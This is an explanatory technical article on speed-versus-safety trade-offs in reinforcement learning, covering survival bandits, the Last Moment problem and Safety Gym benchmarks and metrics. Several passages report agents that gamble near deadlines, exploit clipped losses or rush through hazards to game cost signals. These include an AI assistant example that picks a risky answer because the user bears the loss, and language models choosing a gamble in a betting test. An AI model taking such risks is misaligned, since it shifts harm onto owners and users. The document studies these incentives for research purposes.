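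With three rounds, a player who wins the first $50 has two tries to win another $50, and an 84 per cent chance of doing so. A player who loses the first $50 has to win twice in a row, which has a 36 per cent chance. Staking half the money first is better than staking all of it when there are three rounds, but not when there are two.

Bold play is not always the best strategy, even in unfair games. It may not be best if the chance of winning a round depends on how much money the player has, as *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* notes, citing later work by Dubins. Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005) consider a gambler whose debt grows with every bet, which seems to add a reason to hurry. For this gambler, bold play is still the best strategy for even-money bets in an unfair game, but not for every type of bet.

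### Agents that cannot lose more than they have

An agent may gamble near the end of its time even without a threshold to reach. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyse a "survival bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards and must stop if its running total falls to zero. They call this total the agent's budget, but "reserve" is a less confusing name because it consists of accumulated reward rather than time. They call the number of rounds left the horizon.

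An agent with a reserve of b cannot lose more than b, so the reward it experiences from an outcome Y is the clipped reward

R̃(Y, b) = max(−b, R(Y))

where R(Y) is the full reward. The value of having reserve b at round t is then

v(t, b) = E[R̃(Y, b)] + Σ P(b′ | b) × v(t + 1, b′)

where the sum covers every positive reserve b′ that the agent might have next. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the first term limited liability, since someone else bears any loss beyond the reserve. It encourages risk. The second term is the value of surviving to collect more reward, and it encourages caution. It shrinks as the rounds run out and is zero in the last one.

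Their main example is an AI assistant whose reserve is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If it falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. With one round left and a reserve of 10, the expected rewards are:

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward in full | Expected reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
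| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Clipping turns both possible losses into −10. The extreme answer then looks better than the moderate one because it fails half as often and its failure no longer counts as five times as bad. The agent chooses it to maximise expected reward, not because it prefers risk. With one round left, it makes the same choice at any reserve below 50. Above 50 it returns to the moderate answer, because it would bear enough of the possible loss of 100 to make the extreme answer worse.

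The paper proves three kinds of result about when such a change occurs.

An agent with a large enough reserve is risk-neutral and chooses the action with the highest full expected reward. A reserve equal to the largest possible loss multiplied by the number of rounds left is always enough, so the necessary reserve falls as the end approaches. (One summary sentence in the paper associates large reserves with risk aversion, but this proof shows risk neutrality.)

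An agent with a small reserve and many rounds ahead tends to play safe. It chooses the action with the best chance of surviving the next round if that chance exceeds every alternative's by at least

(g + V_max − V_min) / V_max

Here g is the largest immediate reward that the safe action gives up, and V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values the agent could have from the next round on. The researchers argue, without a full proof, that this requirement becomes easier to meet as the horizon grows, because V_max rises faster than the gap between V_max and V_min.

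An agent with a small reserve and few rounds left seeks risk. Let G be an action's expected reward counting only its good outcomes, and let s be the probability of a good outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest G over an alternative if the difference in G is at least

V_max × s(alternative) − V_min × s(risky action) + b

In the last round both future values are zero, so a difference of at least b is sufficient for the risky choice, but it is not necessary. In the assistant example, G is 9.5 for the extreme answer and 9 for the moderate one, so the condition guarantees the risky choice only up to a reserve of 0.5. Direct calculation shows that the agent makes the risky choice up to a reserve of 50.

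The horizon may have to be long before the agent becomes cautious again. In the paper's calculations for the assistant, the agent stopped choosing the risky answer once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. As a rough estimate, if each of 200 rounds is worth about 7, a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation at once means an average loss of about 70. Asking for more detail for 11 rounds gives up slightly less, 6 per round or 66 in total, and raises the reserve from 10 to 21, enough to survive one loss of 20.

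Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested language models on a betting game. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a golden coin wins or loses $10 at even odds. Over three rounds, choosing gold first gives an expected final sum of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for choosing silver first, even though the golden coin's average payoff is zero. Three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold with three rounds to play and silver with ten. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver with three rounds as well. The researchers present these answers as an illustration and do not claim statistical significance.

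### Harm after the final step

Pardo and colleagues showed the same incentive in their two-state Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or jump to the second state for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, and it receives −1 for every further step it spends there. In a ten-step episode, an agent that jumps on the first step ends with 1 − 9 = −8, and one that jumps on the ninth ends with 0. The best policy waits for nine steps and jumps on the tenth, for a return of 1, because the episode ends before the agent receives any penalty.

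This policy looks cautious for the first nine steps, so an observer who watched only those steps would learn nothing about its last move. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this policy, and the best it can do is stay put.

Something similar happened in Hopper, a standard simulated task in which a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent that could see the remaining time. It hopped normally for most of the episode, then threw itself forward at the end to gain a little more distance, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. The researchers compare this to a photo finish.

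Their remedy, partial-episode bootstrapping, applies when the time limit exists only to make training easier. At a time-out, the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the agent could still have collected from its final state. In the Last Moment problem with a discount factor of 0.99, being in the trap forever is worth −100. A jump on the last step is therefore worth 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, so the agent stays where it is. In Hopper, an agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours.

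If the deadline is real, full bootstrapping removes it from the problem, and the agent no longer has a reason to hurry. A designer can keep the deadline and still penalize the agent for being in a bad state when the episode ends, for instance by subtracting the cost of picking up a fallen robot, but this requires knowing how much the damage costs.

### When the gamble is bad for the owner

Under the threshold rule or limited liability, a gamble can be the best choice for an agent's objective. It can still be a bad choice for the owner if the objective leaves out losses that the owner bears. In the assistant example, the agent gains 1 in clipped reward by choosing the extreme answer over the moderate one, while an owner who bears the full loss is 2.5 worse off on average. The same problem arises if a robot's episode ends at a crash but somebody has to repair the shelf it hit.

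In the survival bandit, increasing a penalty has no effect once it exceeds the agent's reserve. With a reserve of 10, losses of 100 and 1,000 both count as a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safe alternative instead. This is certain to work only if some safe action shares no possible outcome with the harmful one. In the assistant's last round, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction would make the agent ask for more detail, since only that action leads to a neutral reaction. The owner would avoid the disaster but receive an expected 1, compared with 7 from the moderate answer. A bonus for a satisfied user would not help, because the extreme answer satisfies users slightly more often than the moderate one.

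The claim that penalties fail depends on the reward being clipped. In an ordinary navigation task, a designer can subtract 100 for a crash on the last step and the full penalty will affect what the agent learns, as the extra crash penalty did for the car in the queue. The designer still has to choose the right size for the penalty and account for damage that appears only after the episode ends. A separate limit on safety cost, another training method for setting a policy's caution, likewise restricts only the harm that the cost signal records.

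The other remedy is to have the agent plan over a longer horizon. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's advantage in survival. The two examples fit this pattern. The silver coin improves the chance of surviving a round by 50 percentage points, and ten rounds were enough to make it the better choice. Asking for more detail improves the chance by only 5 points, and it needed more than 100 rounds to become the better choice. The theory assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities and has a single resource, so for a trained robot the estimate gives an order of magnitude at best. Longer planning also takes more computation.

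### Letting the deadline slip

The owner may also be able to extend the deadline, and a small extension can improve the chance of success more than a gamble would. If the steady robot takes 100 steps to cover its average of 95 metres, with a spread of 2, ten more steps would raise its mean to 104.5 metres and its spread to about 2.1, assuming its steps vary independently. Its chance of covering 100 metres would rise from 0.6 to 98 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the gamble at the original deadline.

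Ekhad and Zeilberger give a similar comparison for the player who has $100, needs $200 and wins 60 per cent of rounds. A single bold bet succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Staking about a tenth of the money each round succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time and takes 45 rounds on average. Timid play, the slowest strategy, takes 500 rounds on average, so the player can get most of the benefit of patience in far fewer rounds.

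A late arrival may still be worth something, even with a fixed deadline. Suppose every failed gamble ends in a crash and is worth nothing, while the steady robot always arrives eventually. The steady robot is then the better choice if a late arrival keeps more than about 30 per cent of its value. If the reward drops to zero at the deadline, the agent is trained as though late arrivals were worthless, and it will learn to gamble to avoid a delay its owner would have accepted.

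Some deadlines are fixed, because a battery runs flat or a door locks. If missing such a deadline is as bad as the objective assumes, and the objective counts all the harm, the gamble is right for the owner too. Stephens's bird meets both conditions, because it dies if it hasn't eaten enough by nightfall and it alone bears the loss.

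## How does Safety Gym measure speed and safety?

Safety Gym is a set of simulated navigation tasks that Ray and colleagues released in November 2019 so that researchers could compare methods of safe reinforcement learning on the same problems. The robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a separate safety cost for unsafe steps. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a new goal appears each time the robot reaches one. This resembles the warehouse problem, except that a slow robot reaches fewer goals instead of missing a deadline.

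### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels that it must coordinate to steer and drive. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can navigate.

Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal, it drives into a marked circle. In Button, it presses the highlighted button among several. In Push, it moves a box into a circle. After each success, the simulator picks a new circle or button and leaves the rest of the layout unchanged.

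Five kinds of object can produce a safety cost. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not enter. Vases are light blocks that it should not touch or move, and pillars are fixed obstacles. Gremlins are objects that keep moving, so the robot has to stay out of their way. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also has a cost. The difficulty level determines which of these objects are present:

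| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

Level 0 has no unsafe objects, and researchers use it to check that a robot can learn the task at all. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, of which 18 have a safety cost.

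The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route. It has to find its way with distance sensors, which report each kind of object separately.

### How the robot earns reward and cost

The documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* gives the reward for this task in Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym. At each step the robot receives

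r = (D_last − D_now) × β

where D_last and D_now are its distances from the goal before and after the step. (The page describes β as a discount factor, but it only sets the scale of the reward and has nothing to do with the γ of earlier formulas.) The robot also receives a fixed bonus each time it reaches a goal.

Over a whole trip, the distance rewards add up to β times the difference between the robot's first and last distances from the goal, whatever route it takes. Suppose β is 1 and a robot starts 2 metres from its goal. If it backs away to 2.5 metres to get round a hazard and then drives to the goal, it loses 0.5 and gains 2.5, for the same total of 2 as a robot that drives straight there. A detour therefore reduces the distance reward only indirectly, by taking up steps that the robot could have used to reach the next goal.

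The safety cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues combined all the kinds of cost into this single signal in their experiments, so a step in which the robot touches a vase while standing in a hazard still has a cost of 1. A violent collision that lasts one step therefore has a lower total cost than two steps on the edge of a hazard.

Level 2 packs unsafe objects more densely than level 1, and in the Goal task the increase comes from the vases. In Safety-Gymnasium, the level 1 Goal task scatters 8 hazards over a 3-by-3-unit area, or 0.9 per square unit. Level 2 scatters 10 hazards and 10 vases over a 4-by-4-unit area. The hazards alone are sparser there, at 0.6 per square unit, but the vases raise the total density to 1.25.

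### The protocol

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. The first two are the average return and the average safety cost per episode. The third is the cost rate, the number of unsafe steps in all of training divided by the total number of training steps. The cost rate matters if the robot learns in the real world, where mistakes made during training also do harm. The cost limit in their experiments was 25 per episode, so with 1,000-step episodes, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit.

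The researchers acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses. A run that alternates between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one with a cost of 25 in every episode. A long run can also dilute early harm. If a robot takes 200,000 unsafe steps while learning and none afterwards, its cost rate is 0.02 after 10 million steps and 0.002 after 100 million.

When comparing two training runs, Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that does not, whatever their returns. If both meet it after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The final policy's safety cost therefore counts only as a pass or a fail. The researchers argue that safety requirements usually have a threshold below which reducing cost further brings no useful gain.

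This rule makes it easy to rank methods, but the results show little of the speed-safety frontier because all the experiments used a limit of 25. Even a perfect method would give only one point on the frontier for each environment.

### The results in 2019

The experiments covered five training algorithms. PPO and TRPO are general-purpose methods, and here they received no information about safety costs. Their "Lagrangian" versions put a price on safety cost and adjust it during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a new price at every update instead. These are the averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's result in each environment set to 1:

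| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

"Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's average cost exceeds the limit of 25, as a fraction of PPO's excess. Suppose PPO's robot has 125 unsafe steps per episode, an excess of 100. A violation of 0.593 then corresponds to about 84 unsafe steps per episode, and 0.026 to 27.6. A run below the limit scores 0, so it cannot offset a run above it. In the same example, two runs with costs of 20 and 30 average exactly 25 but have an average violation of 0.025. The small violations of the Lagrangian methods are therefore compatible with an average cost at or near the limit.

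The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit but lost two-thirds to three-quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. This result contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, and Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in tasks that were probably harder than those in previous tests.

The loss of return varied greatly between groups of environments:

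| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian: return | TRPO-Lagrangian: return |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.509 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.153 |
| Point robot | 0.348 | 0.565 |
| Car robot | 0.373 | 0.374 |
| Doggo robot | 0.0 | 0.054 |

These figures include performance lost to imperfect training as well as performance given up for safety. PPO taught Doggo to walk to its goals when nothing discouraged it from entering hazards, but PPO-Lagrangian learned almost nothing useful on the same robot. There may well be a safe walking policy that neither Lagrangian method found. Ray and colleagues ran each experiment only three times and tuned the algorithms by hand, and they warn against treating the results as the best that each algorithm could achieve.

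### What the clock does

Because each goal leads to another, the return over 1,000 steps measures how much work the robot does in a fixed time. The following invented example compares three policies:

| Policy | Steps per goal | Unsafe steps per goal | Goals per episode | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 40 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| Direct route, then a 40-step rest | 80 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 |
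| Detour | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |

The policy that rests after each goal meets the cost limit, although its trips are as dangerous as the first policy's. It halves the cost per episode by doing half as much work. If the warehouse needs 25 deliveries, the robot will need two episodes and take the same 50 unsafe steps in total. A limit on cost per delivery would distinguish this policy from the detour, which is safer.

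The return also does not show whether deliveries are late. If each delivery had a deadline of 45 steps, which the direct route always met and the detour always missed, the detour would be useless. Safety Gym would record only that the detour reached 20 per cent fewer goals.

The end of the episode also gives the robot little reason to take risks. In the Queue of Cars, an agent that runs out of time loses its whole reward, which makes a late gamble worthwhile. A Safety Gym robot that is 20 steps from its goal with 10 steps left misses one more bonus, but it keeps the reward for its earlier goals and still receives the distance reward for any progress it makes. A dash through a hazard could add at most a small part of the episode's return. The inputs that Safety-Gymnasium lists for the Goal task also don't include the time left, so the policy couldn't tell when to start such a dash.

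Training can remove even this small effect. Safety-Gymnasium marks the end of a 1,000-step episode as a truncation, meaning an interruption rather than a failure. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice for truncations and applies partial-episode bootstrapping, which Pardo and colleagues proposed. The policy learns as though the episode continued past its last step, so the results can't show how it would behave before a real deadline.

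### Crossing a hazard faster

The cost signal counts steps spent inside a hazard, so the cost of crossing one is the length of the path inside it divided by the distance the robot covers per step. Driving faster lowers this cost, as the table shows for the 2-metre oil spill in the warehouse. The last column uses the earlier stopping-distance formula, with the same reaction time and braking.

| Speed | Safety cost of the crossing | Stopping distance on a dry floor |
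|---|---|---|
| 0.05 metres per step | 40 | 0.23 m |
| 0.1 metres per step | 20 | 0.7 m |
| 0.2 metres per step | 10 | 2.4 m |

With a cost limit of 25, a robot that crosses the oil slowly exceeds the limit, while one that crosses it quickly stays within it. Yet the fast robot needs ten times the distance to stop, even before accounting for the oil, which makes stopping harder, and it carries 16 times the energy into any collision.

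Whether this is a fault depends on the hazard. If the circle represents heat or radiation, the harm grows with the time spent inside, and a robot that has to cross it should hurry. If it represents a slippery floor or a place where people may step out, the cost signal encourages the wrong behaviour. Ray and colleagues made the cost functions adjustable, so a designer could in that case assign a higher cost to higher speeds, but the standard environments use the simple count. The three recommended measures do not include speed, so they cannot be used to tell how often trained robots rush through hazards.

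Safety-Gymnasium also has a group of tasks without this loophole, because the hazard in them is speed itself. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes these tasks as giving a simulated walking robot more reward the faster it moves, but a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed threshold. In tests by Milosevic and colleagues, an unconstrained algorithm called MPO trained a two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to a return of 8,654, but the robot broke the speed limit in 979 time steps per episode. One of their own constrained methods had a return of 2,608 and almost no cost. These tasks test whether a robot can run just below a known limit, not whether it can find a quick and safe way to a goal.

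### Standing still

A robot that stays still, clear of the hazards, has a return of 0 and a cost of 0, so it satisfies any cost limit, although in the Button task a gremlin may still run into it. Under the 2019 ranking rule, this motionless robot would rank above any robot with an average cost of 26, however many goals that robot reached. No robot with any unsafe steps in training could be strictly better than the motionless one, because its cost rate would be higher.

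Nobody would choose such a robot, and Ray and colleagues count a method as successful only if it improves both return and cost. But training can produce something close to it, as when PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised violation of only 0.021 for Doggo and a return of 0.0. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too strong an incentive to stay well within the limit can produce policies that never reach the goal.

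Milosevic and colleagues observed an abrupt change of this kind. In their approach, each violation reduces the weight that the agent gives to the reward of that step and to all later rewards, and a setting, λ, determines by how much. They trained a method called AS-SAC with five fixed values of λ on CarButton, the Button task with the Car robot:

| λ | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11.3 | 232 |
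| 0.05 | −0.1 | 77.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 137 |

Only λ = 0.1 met the limit of 25, with a policy that did nothing useful. Larger values did not make the robot safer. With those values, its return stayed close to zero while it spent about a seventh of its time in unsafe interactions. A robot with a return near zero may therefore be wandering about without getting closer to the button, rather than standing still. Some costs varied widely between runs, so the order of the last two rows means little.

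### Scores in 2026

The same study compares two new methods, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, on CarButton and PointGoal, the two tasks that were hardest for its methods. It also includes older algorithms and the best result from SafePO, a library of standard methods. Returns and costs in the table are averages over the middle half of the runs, and the cost limit is 25.

| Method | Training steps | PointGoal: return | PointGoal: cost | CarButton: return | CarButton: cost |
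|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 million | 25.2 | 50.6 | 16.8 | 333 |
| MPO, no constraint | 1 million | 28.0 | 56.5 | 26.0 | 250 |
| CPO | 1 million | 8.2 | 32.8 | −0.8 | 41.0 |
| VT-MPO | 1 million | 15.6 | 59.6 | 15.5 | 303 |
| VT-MPO | 3 million | 17.7 | 30.3 | 0.8 | 58.8 |
| AS-SAC | 1 million | 25.6 | 57.6 | 0.1 | 311 |
| AS-SAC | 3 million | 18.1 | 23.3 | −1.6 | 4.0 |
| Best of SafePO | 10 million | 19.0 | 22.9 | 0.1 | 11.9 |

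On PointGoal, the best policies within the limit now earn about two-thirds of the return of unconstrained MPO. AS-SAC reached that point by becoming more cautious. Between 1 million and 3 million training steps, its cost fell by more than half and its return fell by almost a third. VT-MPO improved on both measures over the same period, but its cost was still above the limit. AS-SAC's true cost may also be above the limit of 25, because the uncertainty in its measured cost is 11.4.

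CarButton remains unsolved in these results, since every method that met the limit had a return of about zero or less. AS-SAC's return of −1.6 after 3 million steps means that, on balance, the robot moved away from the buttons it was supposed to press. VT-MPO had a respectable return after 1 million steps, but with 303 unsafe steps per episode, and it lost nearly all of that return as its unsafe steps decreased.

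The tasks differ partly because the same limit requires a larger reduction in unsafe steps on some than on others. Unconstrained PPO has about 51 unsafe steps per episode on PointGoal and 333 on CarButton, so meeting a limit of 25 means cutting them by about half on PointGoal and by more than nine-tenths on CarButton. Papers often use the same limit for every environment, which hides how much its strictness varies.

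Longer training can also matter more than the choice between a cautious and an aggressive policy. On RacecarCircle, another navigation task in the study, unconstrained PPO had a return of 35.0 and a cost of 194 after 1 million steps. The best SafePO method was both safer and more productive, with a return of 64.8 and a cost of 20.2, but it had trained for 10 million steps, so the comparison is not evidence that the constraint helped.

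Li and colleagues report better results with a different method, COX-Q, which they tested on five navigation tasks, including both levels of CarButton. They ran each experiment ten times. COX-Q's returns equalled or exceeded those of the competing methods, with the clearest advantage on CarButton and on the Push task with the Point robot. Its costs settled below the limit in both training and testing.

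In the first 200,000 steps, reward and safety pulled the robot's exploration in opposite directions less than 10 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to the obstacles being sparse. This may mean that fast and safe behaviour are compatible at most moments, even in tasks where the total return falls sharply under a cost limit. However, the algorithm was underestimating costs then, so it may have missed some conflicts.

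### Longer simulation steps

COX-Q's scores on CarButton can't be compared directly with those in the table. To speed up learning, Li and colleagues made each simulation step 2.5 times as long as in the original environments, as the developers of two earlier methods, CVPO and CAL, had done. They suspect that *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* did the same, judging by its scores, but its code was not available to check.

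| | Original step | Step 2.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 400 |
| Length of an episode, in original steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a crossing that lasts 20 original steps | 20 | 8 |
| Cost limit | 25 | 10 |
| Share of the episode that the limit allows | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Experience in 1 million training steps, in original steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |

An average cost of 12 would therefore exceed the limit of 10 but fall well within the original limit, even though it represents the same time in hazards as a cost of 30. The discount factor needs a similar conversion. Li and colleagues used 0.975 per step, which is almost exactly 0.99 to the power of 2.5, so rewards lose value at almost the same rate in simulated time as with the more common setting of 0.99.

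Multiplying costs by 2.5 puts them on the same scale, but the tasks still differ. With longer steps, the robot chooses an action 400 times per episode instead of 1,000 and travels 2.5 times as far between choices at the same speed, so it has fewer chances to correct its course near a hazard. But each goal is also fewer decisions away, which makes it easier to learn which actions lead there. Training for 1 million steps also includes 2.5 times as much simulated driving.

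When a researcher lengthens the step, the effect on returns depends on the number of steps per episode. If the episode shrinks to 400 steps, the robot has the same simulated time in which to reach goals, and returns should be on a similar scale. If the episode stays at 1,000 steps, the robot has 2.5 times as long, and its return can rise by about the same factor without any improvement in the policy. Li and colleagues used one episode length for COX-Q and all competing methods of the same type, so the ranking within that group is unaffected. To compare COX-Q with AS-SAC on CarButton, researchers would have to train both with the same step length.

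## What should be measured when the deadline is real?

Safety Gym's standard protocol compares average returns and average costs over episodes that always last 1,000 steps. If a robot has one delivery to make by a fixed time, its owner needs to know how often it arrives in time without doing harm on the way, which these averages don't measure.

### Four outcomes

Each trip can end in one of four ways. In the table below, "late" includes robots that never arrive, and "harm" means any safety cost. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for arriving on time and subtracts 0.5 for any trip with harm. Two invented policies make 100 trips each:

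| Outcome | Cautious policy | Aggressive policy |
|---|---|---|
| On time and safe | 60 | 32 |
| On time, with harm | 4 | 60 |
| Late and safe | 34 | 6 |
| Late, with harm | 2 | 2 |
| Average return | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The two policies earn equal returns, but the cautious one fails mostly by missing the deadline and the aggressive one mostly by causing harm. A longer deadline would help the cautious policy but make almost no difference to the aggressive one.

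Reporting punctuality and harm separately is better, but it doesn't show how often they occur on the same trip. Suppose a policy arrives on time in 80 trips out of 100 and does harm in 20. The number of trips that are both on time and safe could be anywhere from 60, if all the harm happens on punctual trips, to 80, if it all happens on late ones. In the first case, the robot may be saving time by taking risks. Distinguishing these cases requires counting the trips with each combination of punctuality and harm.

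### Measuring speed

The on-time rate is the share of trips that reach the goal by the deadline, and the time-out rate is the share still under way when it passes. If every collision ends the trip, these two rates and the collision rate add up to 100 per cent. If the robot can carry on after a collision, one trip may count towards two of the rates.

Many studies also report the average completion time of successful trips. This can rank policies the wrong way round. Suppose six trips are easy, four are hard, and the deadline is 150 steps:

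| Policy | Easy trip | Hard trip | On-time rate | Average time of on-time trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 steps | 160 steps | 60% | 100 steps |
| Aggressive | 90 steps | 140 steps | 100% | 110 steps |

The cautious policy is slower on every trip, but it looks faster because the average leaves out the hard trips on which it times out. Comparing only the trips that both policies complete gives the right order, with 90 steps for the aggressive policy and 100 for the cautious one. The median also gives the right order if each time-out counts as longer than the deadline and fewer than half the trips time out.

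Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, considered this average and rejected it for other reasons. It does not show how fast the robot could have been, and it rises in larger buildings. They proposed a score for each trip instead:

SCT = S × F / max(C, F)

Here S is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, C is its completion time, and F is the shortest time in which that robot could have reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. An older measure, success weighted by path length, makes the same comparison with distances, so it favours tight turns along the shortest path, even if the robot has to stop for each one, and does not penalise standing still. If a robot takes a direct 100-step route but waits for 50 steps on the way, it scores 1 on path length and 0.67 on completion time.

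Yokoyama and colleagues trained simulated robots to cross scanned buildings within 500 steps. When they tested the approach on a real robot, a policy that could steer while moving was 35 per cent faster than one that had to stop to turn, although both had the same top speeds.

However, SCT does not measure whether a robot meets a deadline. A robot that completes half its trips in the fastest possible time and fails the rest scores 0.5 on average, as does one that always arrives but takes twice as long as necessary. If the deadline is 1.5 times the fastest time, the first robot meets it on half its trips and the second never does.

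SCT also does not penalise harm. In the warehouse, F is 100 steps if the oil does not count as an obstacle. The shortcut then scores 1 and the clean detour 0.71, although both meet a 150-step deadline. If the oil does count, F is 140 and both routes score 1, because a trip faster than F cannot score above 1. A designer could correct this by setting S to 1 only for trips that are also safe.

The score also requires a map and a planner that can estimate F for the particular robot. *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) had to adapt the planner to a robot that turns on the spot and to buildings with several floors. In a crowd that reacts to the robot, F would also depend on how the designer expects people to behave.

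### Measuring harm

A lower cost per episode may mean only that the robot did less work, as with the robot that rested after each goal. Cost per goal reached, which is the total safety cost of all test episodes divided by the total number of goals reached, corrects for this.

Cost per goal depends on whether episodes are combined before or after dividing. If one episode has ten goals and a cost of 5, and another has one goal and a cost of 20, dividing total cost by total goals gives 25 / 11, or 2.3. Averaging the two episodes' ratios gives 10.3, because the episode with one goal then counts as much as the one with ten. Cost per goal is undefined for a robot that reaches no goals, so it cannot replace separate figures for cost and goals.

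Total cost also does not show how long each violation lasted. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost. The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones.

Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps, applies to training. For each episode, it divides the longest unsafe run by the episode's length. It then takes the highest result in each batch of episodes and averages these across batches. The table gives results for the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, where each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The run lengths come from the last third of training and cover only the worst 10 per cent of batches. The other columns come from tests of the final policies.

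| Method | Longest unsafe run, share of episode | Return | Average cost | Average cost, worst half of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 39% | −1.57 | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| CPO | 19% | −0.36 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 10% | 25.73 | 57.1 | 83.0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest average cost, close to the limit of 25, but during training its robots spent up to about 390 steps in a row in unsafe states. Its negative return suggests that they were not crossing hazards to reach goals quickly.

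Part of the gap between SAC-Lagrangian and the other two methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, comes from the measure. Eckel and colleagues collected ten episodes per batch for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but one for SAC-Lagrangian. If one episode in ten contains a long run, a batch of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such episode, compared with 10 per cent for a batch of one.

Dividing total cost by episode length helps when episodes can end early, because a robot that soon falls over has little time to build up a cost and its total can look low. But dividing causes a problem when the deadline varies, since 20 unsafe steps in a row are 20 per cent of a 100-step episode and 10 per cent of a 200-step one. A test with several deadlines should report the longest unsafe stretch in steps or seconds.

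Results should include the tail of the cost distribution, as the last column shows. CPO has a lower average cost than SAC-Lagrangian but a slightly higher cost in its worst half of episodes. CPO's worst-half cost is exactly twice its overall average, so the other half of its episodes had no cost. These figures come from ten test episodes for each of three training runs, so the small difference between the two methods may be due to chance.

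### Ending the episode at the first violation

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) changes the task instead of the measures. It uses a harder version of the same Goal task, in which an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and touching a hazard ends it with a reward of −1. In the paper's plots of sample trips, a trip succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal within 1,000 steps without hitting a hazard. This is a loose deadline, because the robot can reach many goals in that time.

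Over ten training runs, TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO all learned to collect reward quickly in short episodes that were likely to end in a hazard. The proposed method, TRPO-Minmax, replaces the reward for entering a hazard with a penalty learned during training, roughly the gap between the lowest and highest returns the agent expects from any state. It failed far less often but also earned a lower return. In the original task, where the episode continues after contact with a hazard, it was again the safest in training but struggled to earn reward.

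Ending the episode also changes the meaning of the cost limit. If an episode ends at the first contact with a hazard, its cost cannot exceed 1, so every policy meets the usual limit of 25. A limit of 0.05 would allow at most 5 per cent of episodes to end in a hazard. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their main comparison, after finding that it worked best for the constrained methods.

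Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, ran a similar test in tasks built on the video game *Doom*, with episodes of up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of play. In the ordinary version, a violation adds to the safety cost and play continues. In the hard version, it either ends the episode or brings a severe setback, such as losing every weapon the agent has collected. These are average returns on the easiest level over five training runs:

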